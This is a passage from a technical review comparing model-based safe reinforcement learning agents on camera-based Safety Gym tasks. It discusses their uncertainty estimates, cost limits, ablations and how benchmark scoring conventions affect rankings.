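|---|---|---|---|
| LAMBDA | five sets of sampled weights | imagined cost and reward | augmented Lagrangian |
| ActSafe | ensemble of RSSMs | imagined cost, exploration bonus | log barrier |
| SPOWL | ensembles of cost and value heads | predicted cost of plans | augmented Lagrangian for the policy, relative limit for the planner |
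| UNISafe | ensemble of small networks with a calibrated threshold | latent state, action check | filter replaces unsafe actions |
| SLS² | calibrated bound on one-step errors | planned trajectory | constraint inside the planner |
| Safe SLAC | none | – | multiplier that follows real episode costs |
| SafeDreamer | none | – | safety test on plans, a multiplier, or both |
| AMBS, DEEP-RECREG | none | – | shield checks each action |
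| FOSP | none | – | weights on recorded actions |

### LAMBDA against its greedy version

As and colleagues built a greedy version of LAMBDA, which averages the rollouts of the five sampled models instead of taking the two maxima. LAMBDA generally found safer policies with higher returns, and learned them in fewer steps. The greedy version failed to solve PointButton1, the task with moving gremlins. The paper presents these results as learning curves, without a table of scores.

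The greedy version drops both optimism about reward and pessimism about cost. Another ablation in the same paper helps separate their effects on PointButton1. When As and colleagues removed the cost term from LAMBDA's objective but kept the optimistic reward estimate, the agent earned about as much reward on that task as the full version. Optimism was therefore enough to solve the task without pessimism, whereas the greedy version failed. The loss of optimism is the likelier cause, although the greedy version also had to respect a cost limit and the agent without the cost term did not. If the loss of optimism caused the failure, the most striking result of the comparison provides evidence about exploration but little about safety.

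The comparison also doesn't show that disagreement between the sampled models matters. SWAG may contribute little, and LAMBDA's policies could be safer because the maximum of five random rollouts tends to exceed their average, even when all five use the same weights. Taking the same two maxima over five rollouts from one fixed set of weights would settle the question, but As and colleagues did not test this.

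The greedy version may also have been at a disadvantage because of how it averages. As and colleagues describe it as "taking the average trajectory over the samples". This is harmless if the code averages only the reward and cost values, but averaging the latent states may produce a state that matches no real situation. For example, if two models predict that the robot is to the left of a vase and three predict that it is to the right, the average state is somewhere in between.

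### ActSafe without pessimism

The ActSafe paper has a cleaner test, on its two Gaussian-process problems, the pendulum and the cart-pole. As and colleagues compared ActSafe with OPAX and with a version of ActSafe that plans using only the Gaussian process's mean prediction. On the pendulum, the agent incurs a cost whenever the angular speed exceeds 6, and the limit on total cost is zero. On the cart-pole, it incurs a cost whenever the cart is more than 0.5 from the centre, and the limit is 0.75.

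ActSafe incurred no safety cost while exploring, but OPAX and the mean-model version did. OPAX is not designed to avoid cost, so its violations show only that the limit needed enforcing. The mean-model version is a more informative comparison because it differs from ActSafe only in ignoring the model's uncertainty about cost.

Suppose a planned swing has a predicted top speed of 5.8, with a standard deviation of 0.3 because the model has little data on such swings. The mean-model version accepts the plan. ActSafe samples several trajectories and judges the plan by the worst of them. With ten samples, the fastest would reach about 6.3 on average, so ActSafe rejects the plan until more data narrows the spread. As and colleagues attribute ActSafe's lower score on the swing-up task to this caution.

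The pendulum result shows that epistemic pessimism prevents violations when the uncertainty estimate is good. A Gaussian process on a problem with a few state variables is close to the best case for such estimates. The result doesn't show that an ensemble of RSSMs trained on images gives estimates of similar quality.

The closest test in Safety Gym is the adaptation experiment, which used five seeds. ActSafe without pessimism did not always stay safe after the robot's dynamics changed, but pessimism sometimes lowered the return. It is unclear whether ensemble disagreement protected the robot. Right after the change, the ensemble members can agree on a wrong prediction, as they did when UNISafe's car reached the slippery patch. Some of the protection probably came from the general margin that a pessimistic agent keeps, and some from disagreement that appeared as new data came in.

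An uncertainty estimate was not enough by itself to keep an agent within the cost limit. ActSafe with LAMBDA's augmented Lagrangian kept the ensemble and the penalty but still exceeded the limit. There is stronger evidence that uncertainty estimates help exploration, since the only two agents that found useful policies on the sparse cart-pole task both sought out model disagreement.

### How much weight to give disagreement

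As and colleagues tune $\kappa$, ActSafe's weight on disagreement, by hand. *Conservative and Adaptive Penalty for Model-Based Safe Reinforcement Learning* describes what goes wrong with a fixed weight. The value that theory calls for can be so large that no policy satisfies the constraint, and even smaller values can discourage exploration and make training unstable. If the weight is too small, the agent isn't safe. The method therefore adjusts $\kappa$ during training with a PI controller, a simpler relative of the PID controller in SafeDreamer. At its core is the update

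$$\kappa\leftarrow\kappa+\alpha\,(J_c-d),$$

where $J_c$ is the policy's real cost, $d$ the limit and $\alpha$ a learning rate. This is the ordinary rule for a Lagrange multiplier, except that the weight applies to disagreement instead of cost.

With this rule, the estimate no longer has to be the right size. If the ensemble's disagreement is half of what it should be everywhere, $\kappa$ can double to compensate. The ensemble still has to disagree more where the model is more likely to be wrong, and a larger $\kappa$ doesn't help with a hazard that none of the models predicts. Like Safe SLAC's multiplier, the rule also responds only after the robot has broken the limit.

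### The highest, the lowest or the average

SPOWL builds on TD-MPC2, an agent that learns a latent model without reconstructing its observations and uses the model to plan short action sequences. SPOWL has one dynamics network, so it always predicts a single next state. Its ensembles are sets of output heads that estimate that state's cost and long-term cost value. Latyshev and colleagues tested several ways of combining the heads' estimates on Safety-Gymnasium tasks.

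They first varied how they combined the heads' estimates in the cost critic's training target, which has the same form as Safe SLAC's. Averaging the estimates worked best. With the highest estimate, the critic overestimated cost and the policies got worse, while with the lowest it underestimated cost and the policies were dangerous.

The size of these effects makes sense because errors in the target compound. If the combining rule adds an excess $e$ to every target, the critic's estimate rises, the higher estimate enters the next target, and the process settles at an error of

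$$\frac{\gamma_c\,e}{1-\gamma_c}.$$

With a cost discount $\gamma_c$ of 0.99 and an excess of only 0.05, the final error is about 5. SPOWL trains its policy to keep the cost value below 0.1, so an error that large would put the estimated cost of even a perfectly safe policy far above the limit.

Latyshev and colleagues then varied how the estimates are combined in the policy's loss, where the estimate doesn't feed back into its own target. Using the highest estimate gave safer policies than using the average, but on PointGoal2 and PointPush1 it lowered the reward without a matching gain in safety. Using more of the heads in each estimate also made the agent safer. A single head did worse than an ensemble, and very large ensembles brought no significant improvement. The final design averages five heads in both the target and the policy's loss, so the ensemble of cost values mainly averages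 out noise. SPOWL's planner is still pessimistic about the next three steps, using the highest of the cost heads' predictions for each.

The compounding problem may also affect LAMBDA. According to its printed algorithm, the critics train on the same maxima as the policy. With LAMBDA's settings, the cost critic supplies about 95% of the target for the first state of a rollout, so an excess that recurs in every target could grow to nearly twenty times its size in a single target. That would be another reason, besides the weighted cost classifier, why LAMBDA used less than half of its cost limit on three of the six tasks. The greedy version would not have this bias, which further complicates comparing the two.

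SPOWL's results apply only partly to the camera-based agents. Its heads all take the same predicted state as input, so they can't capture uncertainty about where the robot will end up, whereas the models in LAMBDA and ActSafe can. SPOWL also uses lidar, which detects hazards that a forward camera would miss.

### A limit relative to the policy

Latyshev and colleagues also tested the limit a planner uses to reject unsafe action sequences. Both forms of fixed limit they tried worked badly.

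In one version, the estimated cost of a plan includes the cost critic's value for the final state. Early in training the policy is unsafe, so the critic's estimates are high and nearly every plan exceeds the cost limit. The reward began to rise only when the estimates fell below the limit. The limits tested ranged from 1 to 25. With low limits, the agent hardly learned, and violations rose steeply as the limit increased.

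In the other form, the estimate covers only the predicted cost of the next three steps, with limits from 0.01 to 1. The agent learned the task sooner because its cost predictions were too low at first, which let it explore. But it detected hazards too late, and the limits small enough to keep it safe greatly reduced its reward. Latyshev and colleagues point out that a limit of 1 could allow roughly one violation every three steps, or about 70 in a 200-step episode.

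SPOWL replaces the fixed limit with a comparison to its own policy. It computes the average reward and average cost of a set of trajectories imagined with that policy. A plan qualifies if its reward is at least the average reward and its cost is at most the average cost. If the averages are a reward of 3 and a cost of 5, a plan with a reward of 3.5 and a cost of 4.8 qualifies, but one with a reward of 6 and a cost of 5.5 does not, because its cost is above average. If no plan qualifies, SPOWL uses the policy's trajectories instead. This adaptive limit balanced reward and safety better than the fixed limits.

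Comparing a plan's estimated cost with the policy's cancels some model errors without measuring uncertainty. If the critic overestimates every cost by 3, both estimates rise by 3 and the decision stays the same. A constant background output from the cost head, which is probably why SafeDreamer's planner fails at a limit of 1 or below, should cancel in the same way. Errors specific to one plan do not cancel. The limit is also only as good as the policy it comes from, and Latyshev and colleagues acknowledge that SPOWL can be unsafe early in training.

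SPOWL makes a similar comparison before acting, and executes the planned action only if the critics estimate that it has at least as much reward and no more safety cost than the policy's action. Plans supplied more than 60% of the actions, and the combination generally beat both planning alone and the policy alone. The comparison uses the critics' average estimates, so again the agent handles unreliable plans without estimating the model's uncertainty.

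### Steering a model towards bad outcomes

Another way to be cautious is to look for the worst future that a single model predicts could happen. *StressDream* (Seo, Veer and colleagues, 2026) does this with video world models, which predict future camera frames from a robot's planned actions. These are diffusion models, which start from random noise and refine it step by step into a video. For given actions and past frames, the video depends only on the starting noise, so the method can select a future by choosing the noise.

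In StressDream, a user describes a bad outcome in words, such as coffee beans spilling or a collision. The method starts with random noise and changes it by gradient ascent over 10 to 20 steps to raise a score. To compute the score, it asks a vision-language model whether the outcome happened in the generated video, then subtracts the log-probability of "no" from that of "yes".

Without a constraint, this search would produce noise unlike the noise used in training, and the videos would stop making sense. A second term therefore keeps the noise typical of random draws. For the robot-arm model, the noise has 57,600 entries, and a random draw almost always has a length close to $\sqrt{57{,}600}=240$. The all-zero vector has the highest probability density, but random sampling would practically never produce it. The term penalises noise whose length is far from 240, whose entries are correlated,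 or whose energy is uneven across spatial frequencies.

Seo and colleagues first tested StressDream on a simulated car whose steering reverses with 20% probability at each step, so that they knew which action sequences could end in a forbidden circle. StressDream found most of these sequences and rarely flagged ones that could not fail. Without the term that keeps the noise typical, it raised many false alarms. Taking the worst of ten random videos instead missed many possible failures.

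Seo and colleagues then tested StressDream on 100 recorded robot-arm attempts that had failed. It recognised 94% of them, up from 54%. The test set contained only failures, so this figure doesn't measure false alarms. They also used the method to fine-tune a vision-language-action policy on 40 successful demonstrations per task, cutting a demonstration's weight to a tenth if steering could make it fail in imagination. The policy's success rate rose from 39% to 71%.

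StressDream's search is much better than random sampling at finding rare events. If a model gives a collision a probability of 5%, five random rollouts, the number LAMBDA uses, contain at least one collision only 23% of the time, and reaching 99% takes 90 rollouts. But StressDream's single model accounts only for chance and what the camera leaves out, not for missing training data. Seo and colleagues showed this limit with a driving model trained without collisions, which could not produce one even when they steered it towards a crash. Someone also has to name the danger in advance. Generating one video takes several minutes, so the method suits checking a policy or a dataset better than training inside the model.

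### Low cost without an estimate

SafeDreamer reaches almost zero cost with one world model, but this is weak evidence that uncertainty estimates add little, because SafeDreamer also trains to a much lower cost limit than LAMBDA and ActSafe, with a second camera and a newer world model.

The direct comparisons don't show whether the uncertainty estimates help. SafeDreamer's background variant beat LAMBDA on cost in tests by Huang and colleagues but lost to it in tests by As and colleagues. In both comparisons, the methods differed in several ways besides the uncertainty estimate.

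SafeDreamer's final policy is also a poor test of the benefit, because epistemic uncertainty matters most when data is scarce and SafeDreamer has seen many hazards by the end of training. UNISafe's estimate, for example, stopped helping in the car task once the recordings contained many failures. An estimate should therefore reduce harm mainly early in training, and ActSafe's warm-up leaves out part of this period.

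A controlled experiment would give every agent the same RSSM design, cameras, optimiser and warm-up data, and vary only the factors in the following table.

| Version | World models | Limit used in training | What the comparison would show |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | one | 25 | baseline |
| B | ensemble, averaged | 25 | the effect of averaging out noise |
| C | ensemble, with a penalty for disagreement | 25 | the effect of epistemic pessimism |
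| D | ensemble, averaged | lowered until its final cost equals C's | whether a plain safety margin does as well |

Version D is crucial because a lower cost limit makes the agent careful everywhere, while a penalty for disagreement makes it careful in unfamiliar places. If C had a lower cost rate than D at the same return, the agent would be benefiting from estimates of where its model is weak. If the two performed equally well, a designer could drop the ensemble and choose a stricter limit. The papers on LAMBDA, SafeDreamer and ActSafe do not report this comparison. The results should include the cost rate over all of training, including the warm-up, because that is where the difference should appear.

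### Checking the estimates themselves

Another way to test an uncertainty estimate is to compare it directly with the model's errors. Berger and colleagues did this in April 2026 in what is, to their knowledge, the first systematic analysis of epistemic uncertainty in RSSMs. LAMBDA had relied on such estimates since January 2022.

They trained RSSMs on four simulated control tasks, with five runs per task. In each run, they also trained five small networks to predict the next latent state, much as UNISafe does, and used the networks' disagreement as the uncertainty estimate. They then used the RSSM to predict 50 steps ahead from both familiar and unfamiliar states. Disagreement was a good measure of the model's uncertainty about a single step, but it did not reliably reflect the error that built up over a long rollout.

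The cause was the drift towards familiar states that also limits UNISafe. Berger and colleagues compared the RSSM with an ensemble that predicts a robot's joint positions and speeds directly. From an unfamiliar state, this ensemble's rollouts became unstable and its disagreement stayed high, which the agent can at least use as a warning. The RSSM's rollouts settled into familiar movements, so its disagreement fell. When those movements had high rewards, the model overestimated the return. Berger and colleagues present their plots of this drift as qualitative evidence, not as a definitive finding.

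Their tasks have no costs, but in tasks that do, the same drift could hide hazards. Most steps in an agent's stored experience are safe, so the familiar states are mostly open floor. A rollout that starts beside an unfamiliar obstacle could drift back to open floor, with a low predicted cost and little disagreement, and ActSafe's penalty would then miss the danger. LAMBDA's 15-step rollouts have less time to drift than 50-step rollouts do.

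A disagreement score can rise and fall with the error without being calibrated. Calibration means that the stated frequencies are right, so that an upper bound meant to hold 90% of the time does so. As and colleagues report no such check for the image-based versions of LAMBDA or ActSafe. UNISafe's calibration covers only false alarms.

LAMBDA's uncertainty estimates would be easy to check. Starting from a state in a new episode, each of the five sampled models could predict the total cost of the next 15 steps, given the actions the robot actually took. If the models reflected the true uncertainty, the real total would be the highest of the six about one time in six, with ties broken at random. If it were highest half the time, the models would be too similar to one another and the pessimism too weak.

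The episodes for this test have to come from policies that the agent trained inside its own model, because a model could pass on random driving and still fail on the routes those policies have learned to take. Wang and colleagues argue that predictive accuracy alone can't establish that a world model is safe.

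## How the agents score on camera-based safety tasks

The papers that introduced LAMBDA, Safe SLAC, SafeDreamer and ActSafe all report scores on Safety Gym tasks with camera images, but their test setups differ. The table covers each paper's main comparison.

| | LAMBDA | Safe SLAC | SafeDreamer | ActSafe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cost limit per episode | 25 | 25 | 2 | 25 |
| Simulator steps per action | 2 | 2 | 4 | 2 |
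| Cameras | front | front | front and rear | front |
| Tasks | six | six | five, without Doggo | three with the Point robot |
| Training steps | 1 or 2 million | as LAMBDA, but 2 million on PointGoal2 | 2 million | 5 million |
| Seeds | 5 | 3 | 5 | 10 |
| Rival agents | model-free agents with lidar | LAMBDA's published scores from images, others from lidar | LAMBDA and Safe SLAC, rerun from images | LAMBDA and SafeDreamer, rerun from images |

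All four papers count simulator steps, but an agent gets only one new image per action. LAMBDA takes two steps per action and sees 500,000 images in a million steps, while SafeDreamer takes four and needs two million steps to see as many. Huang and colleagues chose four because they found that it helped both LAMBDA and their own agent.

### Safe SLAC against LAMBDA's published scores

Hogewind and colleagues compared Safe SLAC with the final LAMBDA scores that As and colleagues had published, rather than retraining LAMBDA. Safe SLAC had a higher return than LAMBDA on PointGoal1 and CarGoal1 and stayed within the cost limit on both. On PointGoal2, it caught up with LAMBDA only after about 40% more steps.

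The published LAMBDA scores have the advantage that its own developers tuned and ran the agent. Both agents also had the same cost limit, camera and number of steps per action, so this is the cleanest of the comparisons between camera-based agents. Its main weakness is that Safe SLAC was run with only three seeds.

Hogewind and colleagues also plot a second version, Safe SLAC+, which trained for two million steps on PointGoal2 and used a multiplier learning rate chosen specifically for DoggoGoal1. LAMBDA had neither advantage, and As and colleagues note that tuning it separately for each task could improve its scores too. The first version, which used the same settings for every task and one million steps on PointGoal2, is the fairer comparison with LAMBDA.

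Safe SLAC also trained faster on PointGoal1, taking 10 hours 14 minutes for a million steps, against 13 hours 20 minutes for LAMBDA on the same hardware. Hogewind and colleagues attribute the saving of about 23% to not using sampled world models or imagined rollouts. On PointGoal2, however, the extra 40% of steps would bring Safe SLAC to about 14 hours 20 minutes, an hour longer than LAMBDA, if training time grows in proportion to the number of steps.

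Hardware makes at least as much difference. As and colleagues report about 18 hours per million steps for LAMBDA on an Nvidia RTX 2080 Ti graphics card, 35% longer than in the test by Hogewind and colleagues. Updating the networks takes about 14 of those hours, with 100 updates per episode at half a second each. A real Point robot would collect a million steps in roughly half an hour.

SafeDreamer is probably the slowest of the three, though nobody has timed it against the other two on one machine. *Imagine to Ensure Safety in Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning* (Gorbov, Latyshev and Panov, 2026) reports 34 hours for SafeDreamer on Safety Gym tasks and 12 hours for the paper's own agent, ITES, over the same number of steps. Gorbov and colleagues attribute the difference to SafeDreamer's heavier world model. Their agents used sensor readings instead of images and ran on a smaller graphics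 card.

### SafeDreamer's comparison at a limit of 2

Huang and colleagues retrained LAMBDA and Safe SLAC using their developers' released code. They gave every agent the same cameras and the same cost limit of 2, so SafeDreamer had no advantage from the rear camera. Across five tasks, SafeDreamer's background variant, BSRP-Lag, had about the same return as LAMBDA and 94.3% lower cost.

We can't tell from the percentage whether LAMBDA met the limit. SafeDreamer's cost would be about 0.1 if LAMBDA's had fallen to 2, and about 1.4 if LAMBDA's had stayed near 25. Huang and colleagues write that earlier agents either need many more updates to reach zero cost or never reach it on some tasks, so LAMBDA probably missed the limit on at least part of the benchmark.

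Agents with similar average returns can also perform very differently on individual tasks. BSRP-Lag matched unconstrained DreamerV3 on PointPush1, a task that LAMBDA failed to learn in its own paper. If LAMBDA failed again in the rerun, it must have had a higher return than BSRP-Lag on at least one other task.

LAMBDA's settings were a poor fit for this test. For use on another safety task, As and colleagues advise retuning the initial multiplier, the penalty factor and its growth rate, and then the cost discount. Huang and colleagues kept the published values of all four. They settled on a limit of 2 for SafeDreamer after trying several, so only SafeDreamer had settings chosen for the limit in the test.

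Safe SLAC may have had a worse problem, the wrong learning rate for its multiplier. Hogewind and colleagues print two rates, and Huang and colleagues list the larger, which is probably the wrong one. If they used it and updated the multiplier at every decision, the multiplier moved 100 times too fast, and their rerun doesn't test Safe SLAC as its developers intended. But they may have only copied the number into their table and run the released code with the right value.

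Latyshev and colleagues, whose agent SPOWL plans in a latent model, showed how much a low limit can hurt an agent's performance. They trained PPO with a Lagrange multiplier on sensor readings, running each task once with a limit of 25 and once with a limit of 2.

| Task | Return, limit 25 | Return, limit 2 | Final cost, limit 25 | Final cost, limit 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PointGoal1 | 14.5 | 8.5 | 19.7 | 13.5 |
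| PointGoal2 | 2.0 | 1.8 | 33.7 | 35.9 |
| PointPush1 | 4.4 | 1.5 | 24.2 | 33.5 |
| PointButton1 | 3.7 | 0.2 | 33.6 | 43.7 |
| CarGoal1 | 18.4 | 3.5 | 30.5 | 7.5 |

The lower limit of 2 reduced the return on all five tasks but reduced the final cost on only two. The cost increases on the other three are smaller than the spread between runs, so they may be chance, but there is no sign that the agent came near a cost of 2. An agent designed for a limit of 25 can lose most of its return at a limit of 2 without becoming much safer.

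Huang and colleagues could reasonably reply that the limit is part of the task, and that an agent that takes a limit as an input should keep to it. Their experiment is therefore good evidence that LAMBDA and Safe SLAC don't reach near-zero cost with their published settings. It is much weaker evidence that SafeDreamer would beat them at the usual limit of 25. If LAMBDA's rerun ended below 25, it would tie with SafeDreamer at that limit under Safety Gym's ranking rule, because their returns were similar.

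### The reverse result at a limit of 25

As and colleagues found the opposite in their ActSafe experiments, which used a limit of 25 and LAMBDA's camera setup. BSRP-Lag did worse than LAMBDA on both return and safety. Each agent had therefore beaten the other under the conditions its own developers preferred. Some of As and colleagues had earlier developed LAMBDA, so they were independent only of SafeDreamer.

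BSRP-Lag's low return in the ActSafe test could be explained by its summed cost estimate, which made its limit of 2 far stricter than it looked. By the same arithmetic, a limit of 25 at two steps per action corresponds to only about 2.5 per episode. If As and colleagues kept this sum, BSRP-Lag's limit was in effect ten times stricter than the limit of 25 they set for LAMBDA.

BSRP-Lag was less safe than LAMBDA, even though its stricter limit should have made it safer. The loss of the rear camera may have contributed, since a robot that reverses or turns can hit things the front camera never showed. The multiplier may also have risen too slowly. Running BSRP-Lag with one camera and then with two, at the same limit, would test whether the missing camera matters.

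The ActSafe test is the main check by another group on SafeDreamer's online training from images. Goodall and Belardinelli's 2026 shielding experiments included DreamerV3 with an augmented Lagrangian, a close relative of BSRP-Lag, but not SafeDreamer or LAMBDA. The FOSP experiments used SafeDreamer with images but trained it offline on recordings.

### SafeDreamer on sensor readings

Latyshev and colleagues ran SafeDreamer as a baseline for SPOWL, training it for five million steps with lidar and body sensors instead of cameras. The last two columns give the average cost per 1,000 steps over all of training.

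| Task | Return, SafeDreamer | Return, SPOWL | Final cost, SafeDreamer | Final cost, SPOWL | Training cost, SafeDreamer | Training cost, SPOWL |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PointGoal1 | 12.0 | 26.9 | 10.3 | 1.5 | 16.0 | 13.3 |
| PointGoal2 | 5.2 | 13.7 | 0 | 4.8 | 22.1 | 28.0 |
| PointPush1 | 12.5 | 18.7 | 7.3 | 1.8 | 7.1 | 10.3 |
| PointButton1 | 0.1 | 10.0 | 0.3 | 5.4 | 15.9 | 26.9 |
| CarGoal1 | 6.6 | 31.3 | 0 | 1.0 | 12.7 | 11.3 |
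| DoggoGoal1 | 1.1 | 19.0 | 0 | 0.3 | 26.0 | 28.6 |
| AntGoal1 | 0.2 | 38.9 | 0 | 2.0 | 21.8 | 27.5 |

SafeDreamer had a low final cost on PointButton1, DoggoGoal1 and AntGoal1, but it earned almost no reward, so the low cost is little evidence that it can do these tasks safely. It also needs episodes longer than 16 steps to collect training data, and episodes of AntGoal1, a task with a four-legged ant robot, can end sooner.

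These scores look very different from those in SafeDreamer's own paper, where Huang and colleagues report that it beat the model-free agents on both reward and cost in sensor versions of PointGoal1 and CarGoal1. Part of the difference comes from the cost limit, which was 2 for all the rival agents in that paper. In the results of Latyshev and colleagues, SafeDreamer also beats PPO-Lagrangian trained at a limit of 2, with a return of 12.0 against 8.5 on PointGoal1 and 6.6 against 3.5 on CarGoal1, and a lower cost on both. However, its return is lower than that of PPO-Lagrangian trained at a limit of 25.

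A difference in input is a plausible explanation for the low returns themselves. Huang and colleagues followed several earlier papers in changing the sensor readings to make them easier to model. One of those papers introduced MBPPO-Lag, which Gorbov and colleagues say trains on the true positions of obstacles instead of lidar. SafeDreamer's sensor version calculates cost from its reconstructed readings, which is much easier if those readings include the positions of hazards. If Latyshev and colleagues gave it ordinary lidar, its task was harder. The camera version would not have this weakness because it predicts cost with a learned head.

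Gorbov and colleagues list the same SafeDreamer scores for PointGoal1 and CarGoal1 as the SPOWL paper, down to the spread between runs. All three also wrote the SPOWL paper, so the two papers provide only one rerun of SafeDreamer. Gorbov and colleagues also report harder tests. On a version of PointGoal1 that gives a reward only on reaching the goal, SafeDreamer's return was 0.5, while ITES, which sets a series of nearby subgoals, had 8.6. In two mazes that an ant robot has to cross, SafeDreamer never reached the goal.

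### How the choice of limit changes the ranking

Gorbov and colleagues used a cost limit of 40 on the Safety Gym tasks, a third standard alongside 25 and 2. Their PointGoal1 results, again from sensor readings, include these four agents. CUP and FOCOPS are model-free methods that approximate the cost constraint at each policy update.

| Agent | Return | Final cost |
|---|---|---|
| ITES | 19.6 | 32.8 |
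| FOCOPS | 15.0 | 33.7 |
| CUP | 14.4 | 19.0 |
| SafeDreamer | 12.0 | 10.3 |

By Safety Gym's ranking rule, ITES wins at a limit of 40. At 25, ITES and FOCOPS are both disqualified and CUP wins. At 15 only SafeDreamer is left, and at 2 all four fail. The policies are the same in every case. (An agent trained for a different limit would learn a different policy, so the example shows only how the scoring works.)

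The limit also affects the normalised cost, since it changes both the agent's excess and PPO's. If PPO has a cost of 60 per episode and a safe agent has a cost of 30, the agent's normalised cost is 5/35 (0.14) at a limit of 25 and 28/58 (0.48) at a limit of 2. Normalised costs from the LAMBDA and SafeDreamer papers are therefore on different scales.

### Dividing by PPO's score

Dividing each return by PPO's return is meant to stop tasks with large rewards from dominating an average, but it gives the most weight to tasks on which PPO did badly. LAMBDA's raw and normalised scores imply that PPO earned about 17.5 on PointGoal1 and 1.1 on DoggoGoal1, so one extra point of return adds 0.06 to the normalised score on PointGoal1 and 0.92 on DoggoGoal1.

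Either LAMBDA or CPO, the lidar agent with the highest return, can rank first, depending on how the returns are averaged. This comparison uses the normalised returns that As and colleagues published.

| Summary of normalised return | LAMBDA | CPO |
|---|---|---|
| Mean of six tasks | 1.53 | 0.70 |
| Mean without DoggoGoal1 | 0.75 | 0.98 |
| Median of six tasks | 0.99 | 0.71 |
| Median without DoggoGoal1 | 0.90 | 0.90 |
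| Tasks with the higher return | 3 | 3 |

CPO violates the safety limit, so LAMBDA ranks ahead of it whether the mean or the median is used. Among agents that all stay within the limit, the ranking could depend on that choice.

Hogewind and colleagues saw the same effect and drew a second chart without DoggoGoal1, because Safe SLAC's large return there made the other results hard to read. Huang and colleagues left out Doggo and reported the median, the mean and the interquartile mean, which drops the highest and lowest quarter of the scores. This is better, but their five tasks still include PointPush1, where PPO's return in LAMBDA's data was only about 1.5. SafeDreamer's return of 12.5 from sensor readings in the SPOWL tests would be about 8 when divided by PPO's return, more than LAMBDA's 5.4 on DoggoGoal1. Any mean over the five tasks therefore depends heavily on which agents learned to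 push the box.

### Final cost against cost during training

A final cost of zero can mislead because it leaves out unsafe steps taken during training, as the last columns of the SPOWL table show. On PointGoal2, SafeDreamer's finished policy had no unsafe steps in its test episodes, but during training SafeDreamer averaged about 22 per 1,000 steps, or roughly 110,000 over the five million steps.

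The two measures can also rank agents differently. On PointPush1, SPOWL had a lower final cost than SafeDreamer (1.8 against 7.3), but SafeDreamer's training cost was about 30% lower. Training cost is the steadier measure. SafeDreamer's final cost on that task varied by ±10.4 between runs and its training cost by only ±0.3 per 1,000 steps, because final cost is averaged over a few test episodes and training cost over thousands.

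The cost rate is also flawed because it depends on the length of the run. LAMBDA averaged 34 per 1,000 steps over its one million steps on PointGoal1, and its final policy had a cost of 11.2 per episode. Another four million steps at that level would have lowered its average to about 16, the same as SafeDreamer's in the SPOWL tests, even though it would have had just as many collisions in the first million. Comparing a rate over one million steps with a rate over five million therefore favours the longer run.

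In As and colleagues' results on PointGoal1, TRPO with a Lagrange multiplier had a cost rate 16% below LAMBDA's but accumulated about eight times as much total cost over its ten million steps. For a robot that can break, the total cost before the policy is good enough to use matters more than the cost rate. Anyone with the training logs can calculate this total, but none of the four camera papers reports it.
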